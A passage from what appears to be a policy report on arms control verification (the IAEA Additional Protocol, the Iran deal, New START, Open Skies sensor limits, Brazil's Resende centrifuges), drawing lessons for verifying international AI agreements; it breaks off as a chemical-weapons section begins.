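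The result was the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including activities that involve no nuclear material. It must also allow complementary access, which means short-notice visits to places beyond the routine inspection points. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working. The older agreements allowed special inspections outside declared plants, but requesting one amounted to a public accusation. Baker notes that visits to suspect sites are far more frequent under the protocol because requesting them is politically much easier.

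The protocol still protects some secrets. States can ask for managed access to shield commercial information or anything that would help others build weapons, and the agency may not use its visits to check every declaration mechanically. States can also decline to join, but more than 140 have the protocol in force, making it the most widely accepted intrusive inspection system.

Baker finds that the strongest verification system in each of three areas (nonproliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans) has had no known major failure, whereas weaker predecessors missed serious violations. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because some violations may have gone undetected.

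South Africa went further than the protocol requires. After dismantling its nuclear weapons, it gave the IAEA the "any time, anywhere" access that both superpowers had rejected in the 1980s, and the agency used it to reconstruct the history of the program. South Africa had no arsenal left to protect and wanted to be believed. Germany after 1918 and Iraq after 1991 had to accept very broad inspections because they had lost wars. These cases show that inspectors can work with almost unlimited access, but they are weak evidence of what an undefeated state would accept while it still had something to hide.

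The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came closer to that situation. The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council had then imposed sanctions. The deal suspended them in return for extra access and limits on enrichment. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. It also agreed to monitoring that the protocol alone would not have allowed, which covered its uranium supply and its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

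The deal also put a time limit on disputes about undeclared sites. If the agency asked to visit one, it and Iran had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide by at least five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran could delay a visit by up to 24 days, which critics thought was long enough to clean up small-scale work. Computer logs are much easier to erase than traces of uranium, which are very hard to remove, so a similar delay would be much more damaging in an AI agreement unless the owner had already made a cryptographic commitment to the records.

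### What inspectors can see now

The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on the parties' failure to make full use of the treaty's commission, where they could have discussed their suspicions in private.

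New START's inspections stopped before the treaty expired. In January 2023 the US State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, and the next month President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Without inspections, the United States became less certain of Russia's warhead numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it ended, but without verification. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. RFE/RL reported that this left the two countries with no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and no inspections. They can still monitor each other by satellite, but the treaty no longer bars them from hiding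 missiles from satellites.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same countries have had such a dialogue since 2010 and that no negotiations on a new treaty are under way.

The IAEA has had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. In June 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, expected inspectors to reach the enrichment sites under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. They had not done so by mid-November. The agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to *West presses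 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). It could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which it should verify every month under its own guidelines. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call the refusal stonewalling. As with Iraq before 2003, outsiders can't tell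 from the refusal alone whether Iran is hiding weapons work or only protecting itself from attack.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered Iran to cooperate and later imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it. Inspectors' legal rights under the basic safeguards agreement have not changed, but the great powers no longer agree on enforcing them.

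### A steady rise or a peak

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, comes closest to measuring this history. It uses a database at Uppsala University to score the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements on a scale from 0 to 100, based on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. The number of phases of a weapon's life that the rules cover has a weight of 1.5, and so does whether inspections happen automatically, without the host being able to delay or reject them. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for national technical means have lower weights.

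| Year signed | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| 1971 | Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 1991 | START I | 58.69 |
| 1992 | Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| 2010 | New START | 56.84 |
| 2015 | Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |

Wan and colleagues single out these eight because they scored highest or did not fit the pattern, so the table can't show how the average changed over time. The high scores begin abruptly in 1987, and none of the later treaties listed scores higher than START I.

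The study tested whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. On average they do, but the gap between high-risk and low-risk treaties is only 13.97 points. START I and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both cover weapons of mass destruction, are almost 40 points apart. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and equal ability to insist on inspections. They find verification weaker in agreements among many states, even for equally dangerous weapons.

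The scores need careful reading, partly because the researchers chose the weights themselves during a two-day event. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. New START scores less than two points below START I, although it removed the permanent factory monitors, probably the most intrusive part of the older treaty. The Antarctic Treaty scores very low, although it lets observers go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. States could accept that in 1959 because nobody kept military secrets there. The scores also measure treaty rules rather than practice, so New START's score stayed the same when Russia stopped admitting inspectors. The database contains only agreements, so it leaves out the failures of 1946 and 1964 and the complete test ban that states did not reach in 1963. It therefore cannot show how often a demand for inspections prevented a deal.

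Mayhew and colleagues see a progression toward more intrusive verification, though not a linear one. That describes the IAEA fairly well, since the Additional Protocol remains in force in most of the world despite the breakdown in Iran. It seems to fit Washington and Moscow less well. They accepted almost no inspections of their weapons for four decades, then allowed a great many within a few years, and now allow none. Technology cannot explain the decline, because the sensors and procedures of 1991 would still work. Panda also considers domestic and international politics the main obstacle to verification throughout the nuclear era.

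An AI agreement between the United States and China would be between rivals, so the US-Russian record is probably the better guide to it. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to begin with reporting and agreed triggers for closer inspection, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to obtain. Baker also favors starting with a limited system, since each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. But he would give it the legal powers to expand quickly when a crisis creates the political will. Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light in 1991, and the IAEA board took until 1997 to approve a protocol in response, which states then had to join one by one. Frontier AI changes so much in six years that a similar delay could leave inspectors asking for access to the wrong things.

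## Sensor resolution limits in the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory but set a numerical limit on how much detail their images could show. Most inspection rules specify where inspectors may go, but this treaty also specified how much a permitted instrument could record. An AI agreement would face the same question with a power meter or a network tap.

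The idea behind the Open Skies Treaty dates to 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed at a summit in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal left the details to later talks, and Soviet leaders rejected it as a plan for espionage. The United States photographed Soviet territory anyway, from spy planes until the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960, and then from satellites. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, partly to test whether Mikhail Gorbachev was sincere about openness. This time the negotiators included the allies of both sides and specified what the cameras would be allowed to do.

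### Four sensors and their limits

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which they can be told apart, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. Aircraft could carry four types of sensor.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution allowed | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 cm | Large military vehicles, aircraft, ships, buildings | Small fittings, such as a tank's antenna |
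| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same | The same |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | Shapes of warm objects, even at night | Objects as warm as their surroundings |
| Radar | 3 m | Ships and large structures, in darkness or through cloud | The type of a vehicle |

At a resolution of 30 centimeters, a tank about 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide covers roughly 23 by 12 squares, but at the radar limit it covers only about two by one. The physicist Spitzer (2019) says in *Cooperative transparency* that the negotiators chose 30 centimeters so that observers could detect major equipment without studying it closely. The limit protected the details of a tank's design, but only a roof or a cover could hide how many tanks there were and where they stood.

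The parties seem to have bargained over some of the other numbers. According to Spitzer, the infrared limit was a compromise between the resolution of ordinary cameras and what commercial infrared sensors could then achieve from about 1,000 meters. The treaty also barred infrared scanners until the end of 2005 unless both states agreed to use them. It allowed only sensors that every party could buy commercially, so the states with the best spy cameras could not bring them. Even so, the Russian military feared espionage and opposed ratification. Russia ratified only in 2001, after a long deadlock between its parliament and President Yeltsin, and the treaty took effect in January 2002. Before then, the parties flew more than 400 trial flights by mutual agreement.

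### Checking the aircraft

A limit on resolution is useful to a host only if the host can check the visitor's camera. Before a type of aircraft entered service, its owner had to let the other parties examine it. The annexes in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* allowed up to 40 foreign examiners, no more than four from any one state. They had three eight-hour periods to inspect the aircraft on the ground, and the owner had to open panels and compartments for them. The aircraft then flew over a test target of black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar the examiners could pick out on the film gave the camera's resolution. If they could not agree on the result, the aircraft could not make observation flights.

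The host checked again when the aircraft arrived for a mission. Up to ten inspectors could search it for eight hours with X-ray equipment and video probes, looking for hidden devices or a changed lens. The host could also demand a demonstration flight over a test target near the airfield. If it thought a camera was too sharp, it could propose that the aircraft fly higher or prohibit the flight. Covers that opened only from outside the aircraft blocked the sensors on the flights in and out of the country. During the mission the host usually had at least two flight monitors on board, plus one at each sensor station.

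A host could instead provide its own aircraft, which gave it a reason to fit poor cameras. The treaty therefore required such an aircraft to carry sensors at the full permitted capability. The limits thus kept images from being too sharp for the host or too blurred for the observers.

The crew could not transmit pictures from the air. Both sides watched the film being sealed, and each could send officials to watch the other develop it. If the observers' aircraft produced two original negatives, the host chose which one to take, so the observers gained nothing by making one worse. The host always knew what its visitors had photographed, and any other party to the treaty could request copies.

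The treaty also limited the number of flights. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, Russia and Belarus 42 between them, Germany 12 and Portugal two, and no state could make more flights than it had to accept. Observers gave 72 hours' notice of their arrival and submitted their route at least 24 hours before the flight. They could fly over any point in the country but not circle over it. The US Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that the 72 hours' notice gave the host time to suspend sensitive exercises.

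### How high the camera must fly

The same camera takes a coarser picture from higher up, so the treaty could enforce one resolution for many different cameras by giving each a minimum height. Resolution grows in proportion to height. Suppose that a camera resolves 15 centimeters from 1,000 meters. To meet the 30-centimeter limit, it must fly at

1,000 m × (30 cm ÷ 15 cm) = 2,000 m

or higher. Host monitors then need only watch the aircraft's altitude, which is much easier than judging the sharpness of pictures during a flight.

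Hills complicate this. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) set the lowest permitted altitude for each leg of a flight as

A = E + H_min,

where E is the highest ground under that leg and H_min is the camera's certified minimum height. If the highest ground is 800 meters above sea level, the example camera must fly at 2,800 meters. Over a valley floor at 200 meters it is then 2,600 meters up and resolves only 39 centimeters. The rule favors the host in rough country. The commission, in which all the parties sat, also corrected for temperature and air pressure, because both affect an altimeter. If air traffic rules forced an aircraft onto a standard flight level, the resolution could differ from 30 centimeters by up to 5 centimeters either way.

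The treaty limited image resolution far more tightly than the area photographed, so observers with a sharper camera could cover more ground by flying higher. A Russian digital system had separate groups of lenses for different heights. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, it photographed a strip less than 3 kilometers wide from about 1,100 meters and one about 12 kilometers wide from about 6,600 meters.

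A host could also make the images less sharp by requiring the aircraft to fly higher. At 6,000 meters, the example camera's resolution would fall to 90 centimeters, much coarser than the agreed limit allows. Spitzer mentions disputes over hosts that required high flight levels, including over Moscow and Chechnya and in Norway and Canada, though some arose from ordinary differences in air traffic rules.

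### Digital cameras and commercial satellites

The first Open Skies aircraft used film, mostly black and white. In 2006 the parties began working seriously to admit digital cameras, and in 2013 Russia was the first to present one for certification. The United States took eight months to sign the certificate. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that suspected the camera could gather more information than film. Their opponents within the government eventually won by arguing that a digital image at 30-centimeter resolution was equivalent to a film image at the same resolution.

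That was true of the resolution, but the suspicious agencies had reason for concern. The new cameras recorded color, and some recorded near-infrared light, which can expose camouflage made of cut branches because dying leaves reflect it differently. Computers could also process and compare digital files much more easily than film. All parties gained these advantages, which the treaty's resolution limit did not restrict. Daley's concern that better analysis makes the same evidence more revealing therefore has a precedent in a much simpler technology.

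The parties guarded against cheating in the digital system by supervising every step from capture to copying. Owners had to document their software for all parties. Experts from both sides watched operators turn the raw data into images, copy the images and erase the raw data, then checked the erasure. The resulting images were more trustworthy than commercial satellite images, which a company processes alone using methods it does not disclose.

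Meanwhile, commercial satellites caught up with the treaty's resolution limit. When the parties signed the treaty, France's SPOT satellites, a leading commercial source, offered a resolution of 10 meters, more than 30 times coarser than an Open Skies photograph. By 2017, customers could buy satellite images at 25 centimeters, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). In 2019, Spitzer judged that the best commercial satellites roughly matched the treaty limit. By either assessment, a 30-centimeter aerial photograph now revealed little that a customer could not get from a satellite, given enough money and clear skies.

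Aircraft kept some advantages over satellites. They could fly under cloud, and their infrared images were far sharper than those from the Landsat satellites, whose resolution Spitzer gives as 60 meters. One flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites for less than the same number of satellite images would cost. Germany paid about €50,000 a flight to rent a Swedish aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* stresses the value of the flights to countries without their own satellites.

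### Closed areas and withdrawals

Most of the serious disputes concerned where aircraft could fly. Russia refused flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognizes as independent states. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometers of the border of any state that is not a party to it, but the other parties regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which is a party. The restriction protected little military information, since a panoramic camera can photograph ground more than 10 kilometers to the side. Georgia nevertheless began refusing Russian flights in 2012, and the dispute stopped all flights under the treaty in 2018.

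The dispute over Kaliningrad mattered more to defense ministries. This Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania contains naval bases, early warning radars and missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometers and claimed a single flight could still photograph up to 98% of the territory. Spitzer thinks that much coverage would require a panoramic camera at an altitude of 10 kilometers and an almost cloudless sky, but that one flight in good weather could probably cover most of the known military sites. The United States called the limit a violation. In 2017 it restricted Russian flights over Hawaii and closed some airfields to overnight stops, and Russia closed three of its own airfields to American missions.

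The Trump administration also accused Russia of espionage, saying it had "weaponized" the treaty to target "critical infrastructure" in the United States and Europe (The Moscow Times, 2021). Russia could have photographed such sites without breaking the resolution limit. The treaty opened the entire territory to overflight, including power stations, and a photograph sharp enough to show a tank also shows a transformer yard. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that the Americans were misrepresenting technical issues as violations, according to Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*.

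The United States left the treaty in November 2020. Two months later, Russia announced that it would also leave, citing a lack of progress in keeping the treaty working without the Americans, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Leaving Open Skies Military Treaty* (2021). After the American exit, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia, and Moscow would have had to trust them not to share the pictures with the United States. Russia's withdrawal took effect in December 2021.

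According to SIPRI, an institute in Stockholm that studies arms and conflict, the other 32 parties pledged to continue, but they can no longer fly over the United States or Russia. This removed most of the treaty's purpose for the allies because, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*, most Canadian and European flights had been over Russia. The treaty is still formally in force, and its parties still meet. At a review conference in October 2025, Belarus said it would stay in, BelTA's *MFA* (2025) reported.

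In September 2019, Spitzer judged that the treaty had proved durable, citing investment by Russia, Germany and the United States in new aircraft and cameras. The United States announced its withdrawal eight months later. Agreed sensor limits and careful certification had kept the flights going through years of hostility, but they gave neither the United States nor Russia a strong enough reason to stay.

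### What AI monitoring could borrow

Negotiators on AI could cap a measurement's resolution in the same way, and some prototype filters already restrict what a monitor may release. A power meter at a data center might report one average a day, which would show heavy use but not each interruption in a training run. Before installing it, both sides could run known programs on the chips, much as Open Skies aircraft flew over bars of known size, and see which programs they could tell apart from the readings. The inspected party could take the meter apart to look for hidden sensors and receive a copy of every reading. A minimum resolution would matter as much as a maximum, especially if the inspected party supplied the meter.

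Open Skies let any party request photographs of another party's bases. The same rule in an AI agreement would be much riskier, because a data center's records could reveal a company's secrets to all its foreign competitors at once. Advance notice would also work badly. In 24 hours a host can cover a tank but cannot move a missile base, whereas a data center can switch to permitted work within minutes. The meter would therefore have to run all the time, and a continuous record reveals patterns that an occasional photograph does not.

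A cap is also harder to choose for AI. Camera resolution follows a simple physical law, yet the parties still needed two years after signing to agree on how to calculate altitudes. No comparable law connects the detail in a power record to the secrets it could reveal, and better analysis will reveal more from the same record. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to tighten its caps. The Open Skies commission could update sensor rules without another ratification, but it decided by consensus, so any party that benefited from a loose cap could have blocked a stricter one.

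Open Skies also had an easier task, because it limited no weapons. Governments used the pictures to help check other treaties, but nobody had to prove that 30 centimeters was sharp enough to detect cheating. Spitzer quotes the arms control expert Michael Krepon as saying that the treaty had always been about symbolism more than data. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the negotiators set a maximum level of openness without having to meet a minimum. A resolution limit for AI verification would have to be coarse enough for a data center's owner to accept and still fine enough to reveal a forbidden training run. The Open Skies record cannot show whether such a limit exists.

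## Brazil's shielded centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges in its new uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. IAEA inspectors, unlike the Open Skies observers, have to establish that nobody has diverted uranium to weapons, so the agency had to decide whether it could establish this without seeing the machines.

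### Why rotor designs are secret

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb typically needs 90% or more. In a gas centrifuge plant, operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into upright cylinders called rotors, which spin extremely fast. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift toward the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The cascade produces two streams, the enriched product and the depleted remainder, known as tails.

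A faster or longer rotor separates more uranium, but it is harder to keep steady. Whoever solves that problem can sell cheaper fuel. TerraDaily reported Brazil's claim that magnets held both ends of its rotor without touching them and that this saved on maintenance. According to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004), Brazil said the technology had taken 20 years of research and $1 billion.

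The same machines can keep enriching uranium until it is usable in a bomb. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An inspector who learned how to build a good rotor could spread the capability that safeguards exist to contain, so even governments with no interest in Brazil's profits had a reason to want the design kept secret.

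### The Hexapartite compromise

Enrichment companies and inspectors had been arguing about this since the 1970s. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes more than a decade of disagreement, largely over access to sensitive areas, before six countries with centrifuge technology agreed to work on a common approach. Australia, Japan, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands began the project in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium as partners but could not agree among themselves, and by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

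In 1983 the project settled on what Menzel (1984) calls limited-frequency unannounced access in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors do much of their work outside the cascade hall but may enter it a limited number of times, without advance warning of the day. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* says the project wanted inspectors to use a go/no-go measurement inside the hall, from which they need to learn only whether the gas is within the declared enrichment limit.

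Surprise visits work only if the operator has too little time to hide a violation, but the operator also needs enough time to cover a secret. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil reportedly thought two hours was too short to shield its centrifuges. Permanent panels solved that problem but made verification harder for the IAEA.

### From refusal to settlement

Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil, the state fuel company, hired the navy in 2000 to build the plant with navy-designed centrifuges. Inspectors came in February and March 2004, before any uranium had arrived. Brazil's science ministry said they could see everything except the centrifuges, ANBA reported. In April they got only as far as the area around the plant, where they could monitor uranium arriving and leaving, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA wanted full visual access to the cascade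 hall. Brazilian officials replied that they did not have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

They also had a precedent. For several years, the IAEA had let the navy shield a group of centrifuges at its pilot plant at Aramar, in the state of São Paulo.

Brazil made the first offer in the autumn, proposing to lower the roughly 2-meter-high panels enough to expose the tubes. On October 19 inspectors saw pipes and valves but not the other centrifuge components. They returned on November 16, and on November 25 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident that it would allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets (Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005)).

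Neither side published the full terms. Squassoni and Fite, citing the trade press, write that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module of four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The new casings were presumably meant to hide the bearings so that inspectors could walk among the machines. The IAEA also got extra seals and surveillance at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades. Brazil began testing with uranium gas in February 2005 and, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, inaugurated the plant on May 6, 2006.

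The IAEA shared the inspection work with the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which Brazil and Argentina created in 1991 to inspect each other after both had run secret nuclear programs. Under an agreement between the two countries and the two agencies, both agencies apply safeguards to all nuclear material in Brazil and Argentina. Marzo (2025), ABACC's secretary, counts more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. The agencies share cameras, including at Brazil's enrichment plants, which spares the operator duplicate equipment. Peixoto (2008), in *Safeguards in Latin American Countries*, notes that they authenticate the data so that each can reach its own conclusion. At Resende, the arrangement also meant that the IAEA had to avoid repeating ABACC's work without relying on ABACC's findings, which complicated the talks.

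US Secretary of State Colin Powell supported Brazil's civilian program on a visit in October 2004, while American officials urged Brazil to cooperate with the inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that President Bush had called that February for limits on the spread of enrichment plants but was not applying the policy to Brazil. According to Squassoni and Fite, the United States backed Brazil because of its democracy and its nonproliferation record. Neither reason concerns how much an inspector could see at Resende, so the settlement is weak evidence that a distrusted state could have kept the same panels.

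### Weighing what goes in and out

An inspector can check a centrifuge plant from its edges because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium. Let F, P and W be the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let x_F, x_P and x_W be the share of uranium-235 in each. If nothing stays behind in the pipes,

F = P + W

x_F F = x_P P + x_W W.

Together these give

F = P × (x_P − x_W) ÷ (x_F − x_W).

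Suppose that the operator declares 100 kg of product at 4% and tails at 0.3%. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, so the feed must have been

100 kg × (4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 900 kg,

which leaves about 800 kg of tails. The feed contained 6.4 kg of uranium-235, of which 4.0 kg is now in the product and 2.4 kg in the tails. The inspector weighs the cylinders and takes samples from them. None of this requires knowing how fast a rotor spins or what holds it up.

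Weighing alone would not be enough. If the operator stole 10 kg of product, they could hide the missing weight by adding 10 kg of old tails from elsewhere. The weights would then agree, but a sample of the blended product would contain only 3.63% uranium-235. Seals show whether anyone has opened a cylinder or valve between visits, and cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations record when workers connect a cylinder.

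Real measurements never balance exactly. Palmer and Milhollin (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, warned that the "material unaccounted for" at Resende could be considerable. They put the plant's initial capacity at 20,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, a year. The 100 kg in the example takes about 530 units, so the plant could make some 3,800 kg a year from 34 tonnes of feed. A measurement error of 0.2% would mean an uncertainty of about half a kilogram of uranium-235, compared with the 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium they assume for one bomb. At ten times the capacity, which they projected for 2014, the uncertainty would be about 5 kg. This part of their objection looks fairly weak for a plant of the initial size, but it becomes stronger as the plant grows.

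Their other objection is much stronger. The declared cylinders will balance even if someone connects the centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium. An operator could declare only 90% of the plant's capacity and use the other 2,000 units to turn about 3,400 kg of undeclared feed into 380 kg of uranium at 4%. Further enrichment would yield roughly 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium, nearly enough for a bomb. Inspectors who could see the machines might notice that the plant's capacity exceeds its declared output. Even the Hexapartite approach has this gap because the IAEA does not measure each centrifuge's capacity, as critics quoted by Squassoni and Fite note.

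An operator could also alter the piping between cascades so that each one's product feeds the next, raising the enrichment level step by step. By Palmer and Milhollin's figures, uranium at 3.5% has already received more than half the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

Both methods of cheating require pipes, so the October concession was worth more than it may have seemed. An inspector who can follow every tube into and out of the shielded area can look for an extra feed line or a connection between cascades while learning almost nothing about the bearings. Inspectors would still miss a line hidden entirely behind the panels, so they also need to check the layout before operation begins. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* quoted Brazil's science minister as saying that the agency had verified the plant's design.

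In 2004 Brazil was sending its uranium abroad to be made into gas and had only a pilot conversion plant under construction. To feed Resende secretly on any scale, it would probably have needed a secret conversion plant too. Finding such plants is a main purpose of the Additional Protocol, which Brazil had not signed, so the missing protocol arguably left a larger gap in verification than the panels did. Checking inputs and outputs does not transfer easily to AI systems, because there it cannot rely on a conserved quantity like the mass of uranium.

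### Trade secret or hidden origin

Brazil argued that it had met its legal obligations and that two inspectorates already monitored it. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998, it expected no safeguards beyond those it had already accepted. A Brazilian diplomat said in 2004 that the Additional Protocol's wider measures were unnecessary for an open democracy with a strong record of compliance. Critics could answer that Brazil's military had run a secret weapons program in the 1980s, and that a good compliance record covers only the activities inspectors know about.

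Palmer and Milhollin doubted that Brazil feared leaks, since the IAEA had long protected commercial secrets. They thought Brazil was more likely hiding where the centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company. Germany wanted to try Schaab for selling blueprints to Iraq, and Palmer and Milhollin cited evidence that he had helped Brazil as well. Others suspected a Pakistani design. Brazil's science minister insisted the technology was entirely Brazilian. Some critics also questioned the technology's commercial value, saying Urenco had tried a similar bearing and dropped it as inefficient.

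None of this shows what was behind the panels, and the IAEA did not need to know. A state would cover its centrifuges whether it had invented the design or stolen it, and in either case it could be using them only for reactor fuel. The panels protected Brazil from industrial spying and, if the design was stolen, from having the theft discovered. An inspected party can therefore use a commercial exemption to hide misconduct that the agreement does not cover, and the other parties have to decide whether to accept that.

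The critics' main political argument was that Iran, which was building its own enrichment plant at Natanz, could demand the same panels. Palmer and Milhollin saw no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. The Brazilian ambassador José Maurício Bustani called it "unacceptable" to compare Brazil with countries that had recently admitted to secret nuclear work. Such an admission is a good reason to suspect Iran more, but it is not a legal ground for treating Iran differently. Despite the Resende precedent, Iran accepted more access in the 2015 deal than Brazil had ever granted.

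### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is now negotiating a harder case with the IAEA. Its navy is developing a conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarine, and Article 13 of the four-party safeguards agreement allows "special procedures" for nuclear material while it is used as submarine fuel. The IAEA (2024) reported that Brazil asked to begin talks on these procedures in December 2021 and submitted its first proposal in May 2022.

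The centrifuges at Resende were secret, but inspectors could weigh the uranium. A nuclear submarine, by contrast, keeps its uranium in a classified place for long periods. Its reactor also uses up uranium-235, so inspectors can't just compare what went in with what comes out. To calculate the expected difference, they need to know how hard the reactor has run, and from that a rival navy could learn something about the submarine's patrols.

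Brazil (2022) proposed that ABACC keep records of the fuel's total quantity and composition, and that spent fuel return to ordinary safeguards once it reaches dry storage. Brazil promised to use low-enriched fuel, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb. It says the plan does not oblige it to sign an Additional Protocol. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, Brazil still does not have one.

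The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes a more gradual approach than the one at Resende. In February 2024 the agency held a workshop to teach Brazilian designers to plan for inspections before they build. That September, the agency and ABACC tested a procedure they had developed with Brazil for checking the design of the navy's land-based prototype reactor without exposing sensitive information. Brazil and the inspectors are agreeing on what to shield from view while the reactor is being built, whereas at Resende they argued about it after the panels were up.

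*Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, by the former IAEA official Rauf (2026), regards the whole exemption as a loophole. Rauf accepts that Brazil's talks have reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's, which concern submarines with weapons-grade fuel, but complains that the IAEA's members still do not clearly understand the procedures. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, by Australia's mission in Vienna, defends every state's right to confidential talks with the agency's staff, provided that any finished arrangement goes to the IAEA's board. Both the reactor and the inspection method are now confidential, so other governments cannot yet judge whether the method would work.

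Japan's mission in Vienna (2025) said in November that the Brazilian talks had accelerated. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) said in June that the agency was still consulting the states that plan nuclear-powered vessels. In September, South Korea formally gave notice that it wanted similar talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026), so more than one state will probably copy whatever terms Brazil obtains.

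## Chemical and biological inspections and the secrets of industry

The centrifuges at Resende belonged to a state company, but private firms own most of the world's chemical and drug plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opened chemical plants to international inspectors with the industry's support. In 2001, a plan to inspect biological plants collapsed, partly because drug companies opposed it.

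The chemical treaty bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Its inspectors need to enter ordinary factories because some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas also go into pesticides and inks.

### What brought the chemical industry in

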